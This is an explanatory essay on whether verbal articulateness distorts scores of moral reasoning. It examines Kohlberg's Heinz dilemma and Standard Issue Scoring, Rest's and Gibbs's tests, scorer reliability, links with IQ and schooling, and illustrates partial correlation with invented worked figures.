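# Articulateness as a Confound in Measuring Moral Reasoning

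## What would it mean for articulateness to distort a moral test?

Psychologists mostly study moral development by collecting the reasons people give for their moral judgments. The practice goes back at least to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, whose 1932 book described how children judge short stories about wrongdoing. Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, built on Piaget's work in the 1950s, when he began asking boys in Chicago to respond to moral dilemmas and explain their answers. He sorted the explanations into six stages, which he took to mark progress towards more adequate moral thinking. Critics have long objected that people differ in how well they put reasons into words, so scores based on explanations may reflect this skill, articulateness, as well as, or instead of, moral thinking. Articulateness would then be a confound, meaning something other than the intended quality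 that raises or lowers a score and so misleads whoever reads it. The objection has returned now that researchers score moral reasoning written by language models.

In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town charges $2,000, ten times his cost, for the one drug that might save her. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only half the price. The druggist will not lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Should he have done that?

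Imagine two people who think Heinz should steal the drug to save his wife. One answers: "Yes. She'd die, and all the other fellow loses is money. I'd say the same if Heinz had never met her." The other answers: "The theft is justified, since the right to life takes precedence over property claims, irrespective of any relationship between agent and beneficiary." Both approve of the theft because life matters more than property, and both would approve even if the woman were a stranger. The second speaker has a larger vocabulary and may have taken a philosophy course. Should a test of moral reasoning score them differently?

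The answer depends partly on what a high score means. In *The Child as a Moral Philosopher*, Kohlberg (1968) grouped his six stages into three levels. At the preconventional level, right and wrong depend on what authorities punish (Stage 1) or on one's own needs and the exchange of favours (Stage 2). At the conventional level, they depend on being a good person in the eyes of others (Stage 3) or on duty, authority and the social order (Stage 4). At the postconventional level, people judge laws and customs by rights and procedures that a whole society could examine and accept (Stage 5) or by universal principles of justice and equal respect (Stage 6). The stage depends on the reason a person gives, not on the verdict. Crain (1985) explains in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* that a child who approves of Heinz's theft because he "won't get punished" reasons at Stage 1, and so does a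 child who condemns it because thieves go to jail. Kohlberg later stopped scoring Stage 6 because he decided that his dilemmas did not separate it from Stage 5.

Kohlberg meant the order of his stages as a ranking. In *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, a paper he gave in 1971, he wrote that the steps lead toward "an increased morality of value judgment". Carol Gilligan, who charged sex bias, and Elizabeth Simpson, who charged cultural bias, dispute that ranking by questioning whose morality counts as a high stage. The charge about articulateness would still apply even if the ranking were correct, because it concerns whether scorers place people on it correctly.

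In the 1971 paper, Kohlberg also remarked that people at Stage 6 use moral words such as "duty" and phrases like "regardless of who it was". Only the second of the two imagined speakers talks this way. But Crain reports that Kohlberg insisted scorers look past verbal labels to the person's social perspective, since people at Stage 4 also talk about a right to life, which they base on the authority of their religion or group. By that standard, the two speakers belong at the same stage.

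A scorer has little to go on except words. A child at Stage 1 and an adult at Stage 4 can both answer, "It's against the law." According to Crain, the difference shows when they elaborate. The child can add only that stealing gets people jailed, while the adult explains what laws do for a society. Interviewers ask follow-up questions for this reason, and the questions surely help. But an adult who has the Stage 4 idea and cannot express it, even when pressed, will give an answer close to the child's.

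### What a score might show

People read at least four things into a moral score. One is moral understanding, a person's grasp of which considerations matter in a situation and why. Another is how good the stated reasons are as an explanation. Readers may also treat the score as a sign of character, the settled motives and dispositions that make someone honest or brave, or as a prediction of what the person will do when something is at stake.

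Whether articulateness is a confound depends on what the reader wants the score to measure. A hospital hiring someone to explain hard decisions to families has good reason to want articulateness, so it doesn't matter if the score rises with it. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil grasps why cheating is unfair has a problem if the score depends on the pupil's vocabulary. Even apart from articulateness, the score is only indirect evidence of character and conduct. Crain treats it as common knowledge that people who talk at a high moral level may not behave accordingly.

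Kohlberg was concerned with understanding, and he expected conduct to follow from it. He dismissed lists of traits such as honesty and self-control as a "bag of virtues", and in the 1971 paper he claimed that true knowledge of justice predicts virtuous action. Some of his successors made smaller claims. The psychologist James Rest devised the Defining Issues Test (DIT), a written test in which people rate ready-made considerations. He came to treat moral judgment as one of several components of morality. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 2000) sets out this position.

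The components of articulateness could also affect a score in different ways. Vocabulary gives a speaker words like "obligation" and "impartial". Fluency lets the speaker answer without stalling, which matters more in a spoken interview than in a written one. A longer answer gives the scorer more chances to find something that matches a high stage. Philosophical training supplies ready-made arguments. Kohlberg's account of justice follows Kant and John Rawls, and a student who has just read Rawls can ask what the druggist would accept if he did not know whether he would turn out to be the druggist or the wife. She may have thought the argument through or only remembered it from the lecture.

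Abstraction is the component of articulateness that is hard to separate from moral stage. Schools teach the verbal skill of generalizing from Heinz and his wife to any person whose life is in danger. But generality is also close to what Kohlberg meant by a higher stage, since he held that each stage defines moral concepts in a more general or universal way than the stage below. A scorer could in principle ignore long words and long answers, but could not ignore generality and still tell the upper stages from the lower.

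Articulateness differs somewhat from verbal ability, which tests of vocabulary, verbal reasoning and reading measure. A practised talker may give a better interview than a shy person with a much larger vocabulary. So a researcher who controls for vocabulary scores has accounted for only some of the ways articulateness might affect the results.

### Confound, cause or constituent

A classroom discussion shows why the objection is harder to settle than it looks. Crain describes how Moshe Blatt, a student of Kohlberg's, led a Sunday school class in discussing a moral dilemma. A Mr Jones needs to rush his injured son to hospital but has no car. A stranger refuses to lend him one because of an appointment, so Mr Jones takes the car by force. One boy thought the stranger had done wrong. When a classmate pointed out that the stranger had broken no law, the boy accepted this but still felt that the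 refusal was wrong. He could not say how. Eventually Blatt told him that the stranger's behaviour was morally wrong but not legally wrong.

Before Blatt spoke, the boy may have lacked only the words. If so, articulateness was a confound, because a scorer working from the boy's side of the discussion would have placed him too low even though he already understood. Rest and colleagues made the same complaint about Kohlberg's interview in general. They said it carried a "verbal constraint" because people got credit only for the understanding they could explain. Kohlberg's own results partly support this complaint. In the 1971 paper he reported that children often comprehend reasoning one stage above their own, and occasionally two, although they "cannot actively express" it. If that is right, scores based on what children say will tend to understate what they can follow.

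The error could also run the other way, with eloquence raising people's scores above their real level. Kohlberg had a partial answer to this. He argued that children who hear arguments from several stages tend to prefer the one just above their own, and that they would choose differently if fine words were what attracted them. But this is evidence about which arguments children like to hear, and the question here is how scorers respond to the arguments children give. The pattern is also less clear than he claimed. According to Crain, adolescents in Rest's studies preferred the highest stage they heard, whether or not they fully understood it. Crain suggests that they dimly sensed its greater adequacy, but they may equally have liked the way it sounded.

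On a different reading, the boy in Blatt's class was stuck because he lacked a distinction. Once he had the phrase "morally wrong though not legally wrong", he could go on to other cases, such as a lawful eviction or a lie that breaks no contract. Articulateness would then be a cause of moral growth. This fits Kohlberg's theory rather well. He thought people advance when others challenge their views and they have to find better ones, and someone who can follow and answer an argument should get more out of the challenge. Crain adds that moral advances seem to depend on earlier advances in logical and social thought. Such advances would be necessary but not sufficient, so we would expect some clever people's moral reasoning to lag. Kohlberg described one, a boy named Tommy with an IQ of 120, who was still giving Stage 3 answers at sixteen. One boy proves little, and an IQ score doesn't measure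 articulateness, but Tommy shows that a bright child could take Kohlberg's interview without scoring at a high stage.

The remaining possibility is that the boy did not yet fully understand. One might say that to understand that an act can be lawful and still wrong just is to be able to draw that distinction and hold on to it when somebody objects. At least some of articulateness would then be part of moral understanding. Kohlberg leaned this way when he wrote in 1971 that a protest is neither virtuous nor vicious in itself and that only the knowledge of the good behind it makes it virtuous. But knowing something is different from being able to say it, so anyone who holds this view has to show why moral knowledge would require being able to express it. The view is also much more plausible for some components of articulateness than for others. Drawing distinctions and stating a reason generally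 enough to apply it to the next case look like parts of moral understanding, but speaking without hesitation and answering at length do not.

The three relations can hold at once. A boy's long answers might inflate his score while his vocabulary helps him learn from arguments and his grasp of a distinction is part of what the interviewer wants to measure.

### What a correlation leaves open

Suppose researchers give a few hundred people a moral interview and a vocabulary test, and the two sets of scores correlate at .50. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) We can't tell from this correlation alone why the scores are related. Scorers might be giving credit for long words. A good vocabulary might help people think about right and wrong, or one ability might be part of the other. Schooling might also raise both without either affecting the other.

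A more informative question is whether the moral score predicts anything that the vocabulary test does not. Psychologists call this incremental validity: what a test predicts beyond what another measure already predicts. One way to check is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things go together among people who are alike on a third. If M is the moral score, C is conduct and V is verbal ability, then

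partial correlation of M and C = (r<sub>MC</sub> − r<sub>MV</sub> × r<sub>VC</sub>) ÷ √[(1 − r<sub>MV</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>VC</sub>²)]

where r<sub>MC</sub> is the ordinary correlation between moral score and conduct, and so on. The numerator takes the observed correlation and subtracts the part that would arise merely because both M and C go along with V.

The two cases below use invented figures. In both, the moral score correlates .30 with conduct and .50 with verbal ability. The cases differ only in how well verbal ability predicts conduct.

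| Invented case | Verbal ability with conduct | Partial correlation, moral score with conduct | Variance in conduct explained by verbal ability alone | Explained by both measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .30 | about .18 | 9% | 12% |
| B | .60 | 0 | 36% | 36% |

In case A the numerator is .30 − .15, and the moral score adds three percentage points to what verbal ability explains. In case B it is .30 − .30, and the moral score adds nothing. A researcher who reported only the .30 correlation between moral score and conduct would describe both cases the same way.

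Case A is weaker evidence for the moral test than it seems, because a single underlying trait could produce the same correlations. Suppose the moral test and the verbal test each correlate about .71 with that trait, and conduct correlates about .42 with it. The two tests then correlate .50 with each other (.71 × .71), and each correlates .30 with conduct (.71 × .42), as in case A. The partial correlation is still .18, even though both tests measure the same thing in this example. The moral score improves the prediction only because two imperfect measures of a trait are better than one.

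In *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) examined the incremental validity of Rest's test with exceptionally gifted adolescents. They found no support for the claim that the test measures something distinct from verbal ability, a conclusion that Rest and colleagues reject. Sanders and colleagues advised anyone who measures moral reasoning to measure verbal ability too, which is sensible whoever is right about the test.

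Subtracting verbal ability from moral scores, however, can also remove real differences in moral understanding. A correlation of .50 means that moral scores share a quarter of their variance with verbal ability (.50 squared), and the partial correlation removes that quarter. If scorers were only giving credit for long words, the researcher loses nothing useful. But suppose a girl reads widely, learns the words for several distinctions she had missed, and comes to understand why a lawful act can be wrong. The calculation in effect compares her with people of equal verbal ability, many of whom learned the same thing in the same way, so her gain doesn't appear in the result. Statisticians call this mistake over-control. In the extreme case, where moral understanding rises in exact step with verbal ability and the verbal test measures that ability without error, moral understanding can add nothing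 to a prediction of behavior that already includes verbal ability, however strongly it influences what people do.

The adjustment is even stranger on the constituent view, because it removes part of the ability the test is meant to measure. A researcher with data like those in case A would therefore do better to publish both the .30 and the .18, and to state which account of verbal ability would justify relying on each.

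## How did Kohlberg's interview turn an answer into a stage?

In Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview, people explain their answers, and scorers use rules to turn those explanations into a stage. A person's words could therefore raise or lower their moral score.

### The questions about Heinz

Kohlberg changed the Heinz story over the years. In the older wording, Heinz has already broken in, and the interviewer asks whether he should have. Robinson (1989), in *Moral Development Theories*, reprints the 1984 wording with its follow-up questions. In this version, the drug costs $4,000, twice the earlier price, and Heinz is only considering the theft. He has also "tried every legal means" to get the money, so people can't avoid the dilemma by suggesting he ask a charity.

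The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal the drug, whether he has a duty to, whether it would matter if he didn't love his wife, and whether it would matter if the dying person were a stranger. The interviewer then asks more broadly whether people should do everything they can to save a life, and whether they should do everything they can to obey the law. Optional questions cover a beloved pet, whether breaking the law makes the theft morally wrong, and what the most responsible course would be. Each question is followed by "why?", so the person has to give reasons about Heinz's choice at least six times, and ten times if the interviewer uses the optional questions.

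Later in the story, Officer Brown, who knows Heinz, sees him running from the store and wonders whether to report him. A judge then has to decide whether to sentence Heinz, and the interviewer asks if courts should punish people who break the law out of conscience. In one of the other dilemmas, a father promises fourteen-year-old Joe that he can go to camp if he earns the money, then asks Joe for the money to pay for his own fishing trip.

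In *Measuring Moral Judgment*, Elm and Weber (1994) compare the interview with Rest's Defining Issues Test for researchers in business ethics. They call the interview a production task because people must compose their own reasons instead of choosing from a list. They see this as a strength, since no one suggests reasons to the person being interviewed. But they share Rest's worry that the spoken interview may confound cognitive skills with verbal ones.

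### The faults behind each revision

Kohlberg began with two scoring methods in his Chicago dissertation, *The Development of Modes of Moral Thinking and Choice* (Kohlberg, 1958). In sentence rating, the scorer compared each statement with examples typical of the six stages and worked out how much of the interview fell at each stage. In story rating, the scorer read everything a boy had said about a dilemma and assigned it a single stage. Kohlberg later called this approach aspect scoring, because he had defined the stages separately for various aspects of morality, such as a person's motives for following rules.

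Both methods tied the stage too closely to what people talked about. A boy who mentioned conscience or individual rights could look advanced even if he had only a conventional idea of them. The problem became obvious when Kohlberg interviewed the boys again as they grew up. In 1969 he and Richard Kramer reported that some who had scored high at school seemed to fall back to Stage 2 in college, where they said that morality was relative. This seemed to contradict Kohlberg's theory that people do not return to earlier stages.

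Kohlberg eventually blamed the scoring and his own stage definitions. Under the later rules, many answers he had once placed at Stage 5 or 6 were scored at Stage 4 or lower. This suggests that the first system gave some boys credit for impressive talk. But the lower scores could also reflect new definitions of the upper stages, which Kohlberg changed at the same time as the method for identifying them.

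In the early 1970s Kohlberg's group turned to structural scoring, also called intuitive issue scoring. Scorers first sorted the answers by issue, meaning which of eleven values was at stake, including life, property, truth, punishment and conscience. They then judged the form of the person's thinking about each issue. This was meant to stop the topic from deciding the stage, since scorers now compared one way of valuing life with another. Kohlberg's own scorers reached 90 percent agreement, according to Robinson, but others needed personal teaching and practice before they could reproduce the results.

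Standard Issue Scoring replaced much of the scorer's intuition with written criteria for three equivalent forms of the interview. It also reduced the eleven issues to six: life, law, conscience, punishment, contract and authority. Anne Colby, a psychologist who worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, published the system with him in *The Measurement of Moral Judgment* (Colby and Kohlberg, 1987), and the criteria fill its second volume.

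Robinson, drawing on the philosopher Owen Flanagan, objects that this long revision was a kind of bootstrapping, in which Kohlberg built the theory on interviews with white boys and then adjusted the manual until other people's answers fitted it. Colby and Kohlberg partly addressed this problem by writing the new criteria from a small number of the Chicago cases and having the remaining interviews scored by people who did not know whose they were. This guarded against fitting the manual to every boy's known history, but the criteria could still reflect a way of talking that most of the boys shared.

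### From transcript to stage

Elm and Weber divide the 17 steps of Standard Issue Scoring into three blocks. In the first six steps, the scorer breaks the interview into separate judgments. The scorer files reasons for stealing the drug under life and reasons against it under law, and whichever side the person takes becomes the chosen issue. The scorer also labels each judgment by the value the person appeals to (a "norm" in the manual) and the person's reason for caring about that value (an "element").

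Scorers can score a judgment only if it includes a reason. "He should steal it" gives none. "She's his wife" is closer to a reason, but it could mean that Heinz loves her, that husbands have duties, or that he needs her at home. Crain quotes a boy who had the last meaning in mind, saying that Heinz might want someone to look after the children. That is Stage 2 reasoning, while a husband's love usually belongs at Stage 3. If the speaker says only "She's his wife," scorers can't assign a stage.

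In steps 7 to 14, the scorer matches the remaining judgments to entries in the manual. Each entry describes an idea as people express it at one stage, with examples and notes on how it differs from similar ideas at other stages. The scorer looks among entries with the same issue, norm and element as the judgment. To match, a judgment must express the same idea as the entry but need not use the same words. If there is too little evidence for a match, the scorer may guess a stage, and the guess counts for less in the total.

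The last three steps combine the matches. Each issue gets a stage, or a mixture of two neighbouring stages. A chosen issue then has a weight of 3, the opposing issue a weight of 2, and a guessed score a weight of 1. The weighted average, multiplied by 100, gives a score that runs from 100 (all Stage 1) to 500 (all Stage 5):

weighted score = 100 × sum of (weight × stage) ÷ sum of weights

The figures below are invented, for a person who gave scorable answers on all six issues.

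| Issue | Weight | Stage | Weight × stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life (chosen) | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Law | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Conscience (chosen) | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Punishment | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Contract (chosen) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Authority | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | | 53 |

This person's weighted score is 353. The scorer also reports an overall stage, which includes any stage with at least a quarter of the total weight. Stage 4 has 8 of the 15 points here and Stage 3 has the other 7, so the overall stage is a mixed Stage 3/4.

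With these weights, a difference of one stage on a chosen issue moves the score by 20 points, a fifth of a stage. If the person had said nothing scorable about punishment, that issue would drop out of the average and the score would fall to 346. If the person had said nothing scorable about law, the score would rise to 362, because that answer was one of the weaker ones. Unscorable fragments therefore make the score depend on fewer answers, and the resulting error can raise or lower a poor talker's score.

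### One reason in two vocabularies

The two invented answers in favour of Heinz's theft are a useful test of the procedure. The short one was "She'd die, and all the other fellow loses is money", and the elaborate one put the right to life above property claims. Both speakers would say the same if the dying person were a stranger.

| Step | Short answer | Elaborate answer | Where verbal skill can enter |
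|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by issue | Life | Life | Hardly at all, since both take the same side |
| Find a scorable reason | Scorable because of the comparison with money; "she'd die" alone might be a fragment | Scorable | Finishing the thought |
| Match to the manual | The scorer has to infer the principle | The speaker states the principle | Putting a principle in general terms |
| Draw on the follow-up questions | "Same. It's still a life." | Explains why the claim covers strangers too | Finding something new to say when pressed |
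| Combine the matches | Perhaps one match on life | Perhaps three matches on life | Offering several reasons |

Wording could distort the score most during matching. In Robinson's summary of the earlier, intuitive scoring method, life is valuable at Stage 2 because it can't be replaced, whereas property can. At Stage 5, the right to life takes precedence over the right to property. The short answer sounds very much like Stage 2, and the elaborate answer sounds almost exactly like Stage 5. A scorer who went by the sound could place the same reason three stages apart, a difference of 60 points on the weighted scale used above.

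A careful scorer would look beyond the resemblance, because the short speaker has said that stealing for a stranger would also be right. The whole reason therefore cannot be Heinz's interest in keeping his wife, his love for her, or his duty as a husband. The scorer still could not tell whether the speaker relies on society's view of life, as at Stage 4, or has an independent reason for ranking life above property, as at Stage 5.

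Suppose the interviewer asks what would follow if everyone in town sided with the druggist. The short speaker replies, "Then they'd all be wrong. They'd want the drug if it was them." The reply has no abstract nouns, but it shows independence from the group and a willingness to look at the case from the other side. A scorer would have good reason to consider a Stage 5 match. But the standard list has no question about the town's opinion, so the interviewer would have to think of one, or the speaker would have to raise the point unasked. The elaborate speaker, by contrast, volunteered the general principle in the first sentence.

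The elaborate speaker may not score at Stage 5 either. If asked why life takes precedence, this person might say that it comes first in the law or the Bible, which would give a scorer grounds for Stage 4. Extra reasons give the scorer more chances to find a high match, but a separate argument at a lower stage can bring the result down. Being articulate helps most when someone can give several good reasons and knows which weaker ones to leave out.

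### Structure, content and probing

Kohlberg's main safeguard was to separate the structure of an answer from its content. The content includes the verdict, the topic and the particular values a person mentions. The structure is how the person relates those values to one another and to other people's claims. For example, Elm and Weber place concern for the law at Stage 4 if the person worries about the social order and at Stage 2 if the person worries about going to jail.

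Sorting answers by issue, norm and element protects against some errors because the scorer compares answers about the same thing. But the scorer also has to infer the structure of the reasoning from the words. "He'd go to jail" could be Stage 2, as Elm and Weber's example suggests, if jail is just a risk that Heinz should weigh. Crain explains that it is Stage 1 if the speaker thinks punishment proves the act wrong. The answer fits both stages, so if a child can't explain why jail matters, the scorer has to guess.

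The second safeguard, probing by the interviewer, is meant for answers like that. It gives a hesitant speaker several chances, and it may expose someone who has learned a phrase without understanding it. Whether it helps depends on how the person interprets the questions. Robinson cites the psychologist Carol Gilligan's account of Amy, a girl who began to lose confidence when the interviewer kept repeating questions. Amy thought this meant that her answers were wrong or that nobody had heard them, and her replies became more constrained. Gilligan thought Amy was answering a different question from the one the interviewer had in mind. If so, more probing of the same kind would have made the record of her reasoning worse.

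Helen Weinreich-Haste, another psychologist Robinson cites, objected more broadly that people adjust their answers to what they think the interviewer wants and to the role they believe they should play. She also argued that the questions favour people whose way of expressing moral ideas already fits the scoring. Gilligan preferred a more open interview without a fixed sequence of questions. Robinson doubts that this helps, since it also gives the interviewer more freedom to steer. That seems right, but a fixed list can leave out a question that a particular speaker needs.

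A written interview would remove at least some of the pressure to speak fluently. In *Adapting Kohlberg to Enhance the Assessment of Managers' Moral Reasoning* (1991), James Weber compared two similar groups of managers, one interviewed aloud and the other on paper, and found no difference in their stage of moral reasoning. Hesitation in speech therefore probably mattered little for these managers. But managers regularly explain decisions at work, so one would not expect speaking to be a serious obstacle for them. Both versions also required them to put their reasons into words, so the written version still demanded most of the skills that make someone articulate.

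Elm and Weber suggest that the interview method may work for analyzing managers' public speeches. But a speech lacks the protection of probing, because the speaker never has to answer a follow-up question. The speaker has also had time to polish the reasons and may have had help writing them.

### What agreement between scorers shows

In 1983, Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues published the main evidence on the scores' reliability, or consistency. Independent scorers' results correlated between .92 and .98, depending on the form of the interview. When people took the interview again a few weeks later, their two scores correlated at .96 or higher. Elm and Weber judge the method's reliability to be well within accepted limits. Weber's shorter scoring guide, which mainly simplifies the matching steps, gave results that correlated highly with the full procedure's.

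These figures are very high. A high correlation shows that two scorers put people in much the same order, but it can be perfect even if one scorer always gives half a stage more than the other. Correlations also tend to be higher when the people scored differ widely in age, because almost any sensible method will separate a ten-year-old from an adult.

More important for the objection about articulateness, the figures do not show whether scorers are responding to the reasoning or the wording. Two scorers who both awarded Stage 5 whenever someone said that one right "takes precedence over" another would agree every time, but they would be scoring the phrase. The retest has the same limitation, since an articulate person will still be articulate a month later. Real scorers use a much better rule, but the correlation between them would look the same if a milder version of this mistake had survived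 their training. To find out, researchers would have to give scorers the same reasons in different words.

The sociologist Anthony Cortese criticised the scoring in 1984, in *Standard Issue Scoring of Moral Reasoning: A Critique*. Elm and Weber report that he objected to its standardisation and the room it left for researcher bias. They reply that Standard Issue Scoring gives scorers clearer distinctions between the stages and many more examples, which makes wide variations due to bias less likely.

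Elm and Weber's reply to Cortese is weaker than it looks. His title names the method they offer as the solution, and researchers were already using it before the 1987 manual came out, so the reply can answer him only where the published edition improved on earlier versions. It also deals mainly with disagreement between scorers. If the examples favour educated speech, adding more of them could make scorers more consistent without reducing the bias.

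### Gibbs's shorter measure

John Gibbs, a psychologist who had worked with Colby and Kohlberg on the scoring, set out to make a less demanding test than the interview. His Sociomoral Reflection Measure appeared in 1982 as a written test that still used dilemmas. The short form, which he published with Karen Basinger and Dick Fuller in 1992, replaces the dilemmas with eleven questions about familiar matters such as keeping a promise to a friend, telling the truth, helping one's parents and obeying the law. People rate each matter as very important, important or not important, and explain why in writing.

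This makes the task easier because people don't have to keep a long story in mind or work out how two values conflict before giving a reason. The question already names the value, so a person can write just the reason to be scored, such as "because your friend is counting on you." Scorers match each reason to a stage and average the results. They can still score a person who leaves a few of the eleven answers blank or unclear.

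Gibbs also stopped the scale at Stage 4. He thought Kohlberg's postconventional stages depended too much on the kind of philosophical reflection people learn in higher education, and he did not want to treat that as the natural end of moral development. As a result, neither the speaker who talks about the precedence of rights nor the plain speaker who has reached the same idea independently gets Stage 5 credit, so researchers can't use the measure to study the difference between Stage 4 and Stage 5.

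The written form is still a production task, but it has no interviewer. When a child writes that promises matter "because it's good to keep them", nobody can ask what is good about it, so the scorer has only that sentence to work with.

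## How closely do interview scores follow intelligence, schooling and verbal complexity?

People who do well on intelligence tests tend to get higher moral scores on Kohlberg's interview, as would be expected if it partly rewards verbal skill. Kohlberg reviewed the evidence in 1984 and estimated the correlation at .30 to .50, as Dunkel, Gladden and Mathes (2016) report in *Sex Differences in Moral Reasoning*. In 1983, Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues published a study that followed 58 of the Chicago boys for twenty years and found a positive correlation between moral scores and IQ. Moral scores also correlated with age, education and social class.

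Kohlberg's estimate of the correlation between IQ and moral scores implies that IQ accounts for only 9 to 25 percent of the variance in those scores, so the interview is not simply an IQ test.

Some of the unexplained variance is measurement error rather than moral understanding, because error lowers any correlation. Suppose the moral scores have a reliability of .96, as Kohlberg's group reported, and the IQ test .90. Correcting for error would then raise a correlation of .50 only to about .54. But the interview's reliability is probably lower than .96 among people of the same age. If it were .70, the corrected correlation would be .63, and the shared variance would rise from 25 to 40 percent. Some of the unexplained variance could also be articulateness, which an IQ score captures only in part.

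IQ compares each child with others of the same age. An average ten-year-old and an average sixteen-year-old both have an IQ of 100, although the older one knows far more words and usually reasons at a higher moral stage. In a sample of mixed ages, the correlation between IQ and moral scores therefore leaves out much of the relation between moral scores and how well people can talk. The number of words they know would probably correlate more strongly with their moral scores, but partly because vocabulary and moral understanding both grow with age.

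The correlation can also vary a lot between groups. Dunkel and colleagues studied 106 adolescents who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and Rest's Defining Issues Test at 14. Intelligence correlated .56 with the moral score among the boys and only .11 among the girls. The groups were small, and the Defining Issues Test is a recognition task, unlike Kohlberg's interview. Still, if verbal ability simply raised moral scores, we would expect the same effect in girls.

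### Necessary but not sufficient

Kohlberg predicted a moderate correlation. In his theory, each moral stage requires a certain level of logical thought, but reaching that level doesn't guarantee reaching the stage. His defenders can therefore say that critics have mistaken a prediction of the theory for a flaw in the test.

In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, 50 have the logical ability that Stage 4 requires. Of those 50, 20 score at Stage 4, and nobody else in the group does.

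| | Score at Stage 4 or above | Score below Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Have the ability | 20 | 30 |
| Lack the ability | 0 | 50 |

The correlation between having the ability and scoring at Stage 4 is .50 here. If only 10 of the 50 able people scored that high, it would be .33. So a strict requirement that people have the ability to score at Stage 4 can easily produce correlations in Kohlberg's range.

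A purely verbal barrier can produce the same table. Suppose the ability being measured is skill in putting reasons into words, and 20 people in each row understand the dilemma at Stage 4. The 20 in the top row explain their reasoning and get the score. The 20 in the bottom row can't, so the scorer places them below Stage 4 with everyone else. Tommy, the boy with an IQ of 120 who still gave Stage 3 answers at sixteen, doesn't help us choose between the two explanations, because he belongs among the 30 able people who score low, and both explanations are consistent with such people. A researcher would need to find out whether anyone in the bottom row understands more than the interview shows.

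One partial check is to measure moral reasoning without asking people to compose their reasons. Markoulis (1989), in *Postformal and Postconventional Reasoning in Educationally Advanced Adults*, gave 100 secondary school teachers advanced cognitive tasks and a multiple-choice moral test by Gibbs and colleagues. Unlike Gibbs's later short form, this test could place people at Stage 5. Teachers with higher moral scores also tended to do better on certain aspects of the cognitive tasks. This gives some support to Kohlberg's side, since eloquence could not sway a scorer on a multiple-choice test. But the teachers still had to read and compare written reasons, which takes a different kind of verbal ability.

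### School, city and village

People with more education also tend to score higher. Cheryl Armon and Theo Dawson reported this link in a 1997 study that traced moral reasoning from childhood to old age. Adults are the most informative group in such a study, because children's age and years of schooling rise almost together. Even among adults, the link has several possible causes. College students learn to defend a position in general terms, which would help them in the interview whether or not they understood more. They also meet people who disagree with them, which Kohlberg thought was how moral reasoning develops. And people who go to college may have already differed from those who don't.

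The psychologist John Snarey found a similar pattern across societies in his 1985 review of 45 studies from 27 countries. Nearly all the urban samples showed some postconventional reasoning, but those from traditional villages and tribal societies showed none. The lower stages appeared almost everywhere. The textbook chapter *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg's Theory*, from Maricopa Community Colleges, cites the review as support for Kohlberg, since people seem to go through the stages in the same order but at different rates.

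This does not show that villagers understand less about right and wrong. Kohlberg could say that people develop Stage 5 ideas only when they have to live under institutions shared with strangers, and that a small community gives them less reason to. A critic could answer that villagers have less practice in the kind of talk that scorers recognise. Snarey thought that the manual missed some principled reasoning based on community and solidarity. That problem is separate from articulateness, because even an eloquent villager would lose points if the manual had no entry for the principle.

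Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller argued in *Culture and Moral Development*, a chapter of *The Emergence of Morality in Young Children* (1987), that the interview favours people who can argue like moral philosophers. People may grasp a moral concept and use it every day without being able to reflect on it aloud, which is what the interviewer asks them to do.

The three researchers therefore asked about particular acts. They interviewed adults and children aged five to thirteen in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in India, and in Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood in Chicago. The Indian families were Brahmans and "Untouchables". The acts included a widow eating fish and an eldest son having his hair cut the day after his father's death. The researchers started from a procedure of the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who separates moral rules from conventions by asking questions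 that a child can answer in a word or two, such as whether an act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it.

Such questions can reveal that a five-year-old regards an obligation as more than a local custom. Kohlberg, however, thought that a genuine idea of moral obligation came only with Stages 5 and 6 and grew out of the conventional ideas of Stages 3 and 4. He could reply that the child's answer doesn't show why the child thinks the act is wrong. A child at Stage 1 may think that adults' rules bind everyone everywhere without having a moral principle. So the short questions make it easier to show that one has a moral concept, but they leave out the reasons Kohlberg used to tell the stages apart.

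### Scoring an argument for its complexity

In several studies, Dawson tested whether moral scores would come out much the same if a scorer ignored what people said about life, law and duty and looked only at how complex their arguments were. She describes the studies in *Layers of Structure* (2001), a paper in the Jean Piaget Society's periodical.

The alternative method, developed by the psychologist Michael Commons and his colleagues, ranks tasks by hierarchical complexity. An action belongs to a higher order if it organises actions of the order below, is defined in terms of them, and produces something they could not produce alone. In an interview, the scorer looks at how abstract the ideas are and at the logic that connects them. The rough, invented examples below show how this works with the Heinz dilemma.

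| Order of complexity | Kohlberg's corresponding stage | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 2 | "She'll die, and he can make more of the drug." |
| Abstract | 2/3 | "Life is important." |
| Formal | 3 | "Life matters more than property, because you can't replace it." |
| Systematic | 4 | An account of how a society's rules on property, rescue and punishment depend on one another |
| Metasystematic | 5 | A principle for comparing whole systems of rules and choosing between them |

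The method gives no credit for holding a particular moral view, or any moral view, and a scorer can apply it to an answer about science. If Kohlberg's stages measured something specifically moral, stage scores would probably differ from this method's scores fairly often.

Moral interview scores closely followed scores for hierarchical complexity in two studies. In the first, Dawson compared three interviews, using Kohlberg's scoring system for his dilemmas, Armon's system for Armon's questions about the good life, and hierarchical complexity for questions about good education. The scores correlated between .90 and .97 after a correction for measurement error. She and two colleagues then applied both Kohlberg's system and the complexity system to 378 moral interviews with people aged 5 to 86. The corrected correlation was .92, so the two sets of scores shared about 85 percent of their variance.

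This figure isn't comparable with the 9 to 25 percent for IQ, so it doesn't show that complexity matters far more than intelligence. In the study of 378 interviews, both scores came from the same words on the same occasion, so being tired or talkative that day would have affected both. The wide range of ages also raised the correlation, whereas IQ scores are adjusted for age. The agreement between the three interviews is more impressive in one respect, because they covered different subjects.

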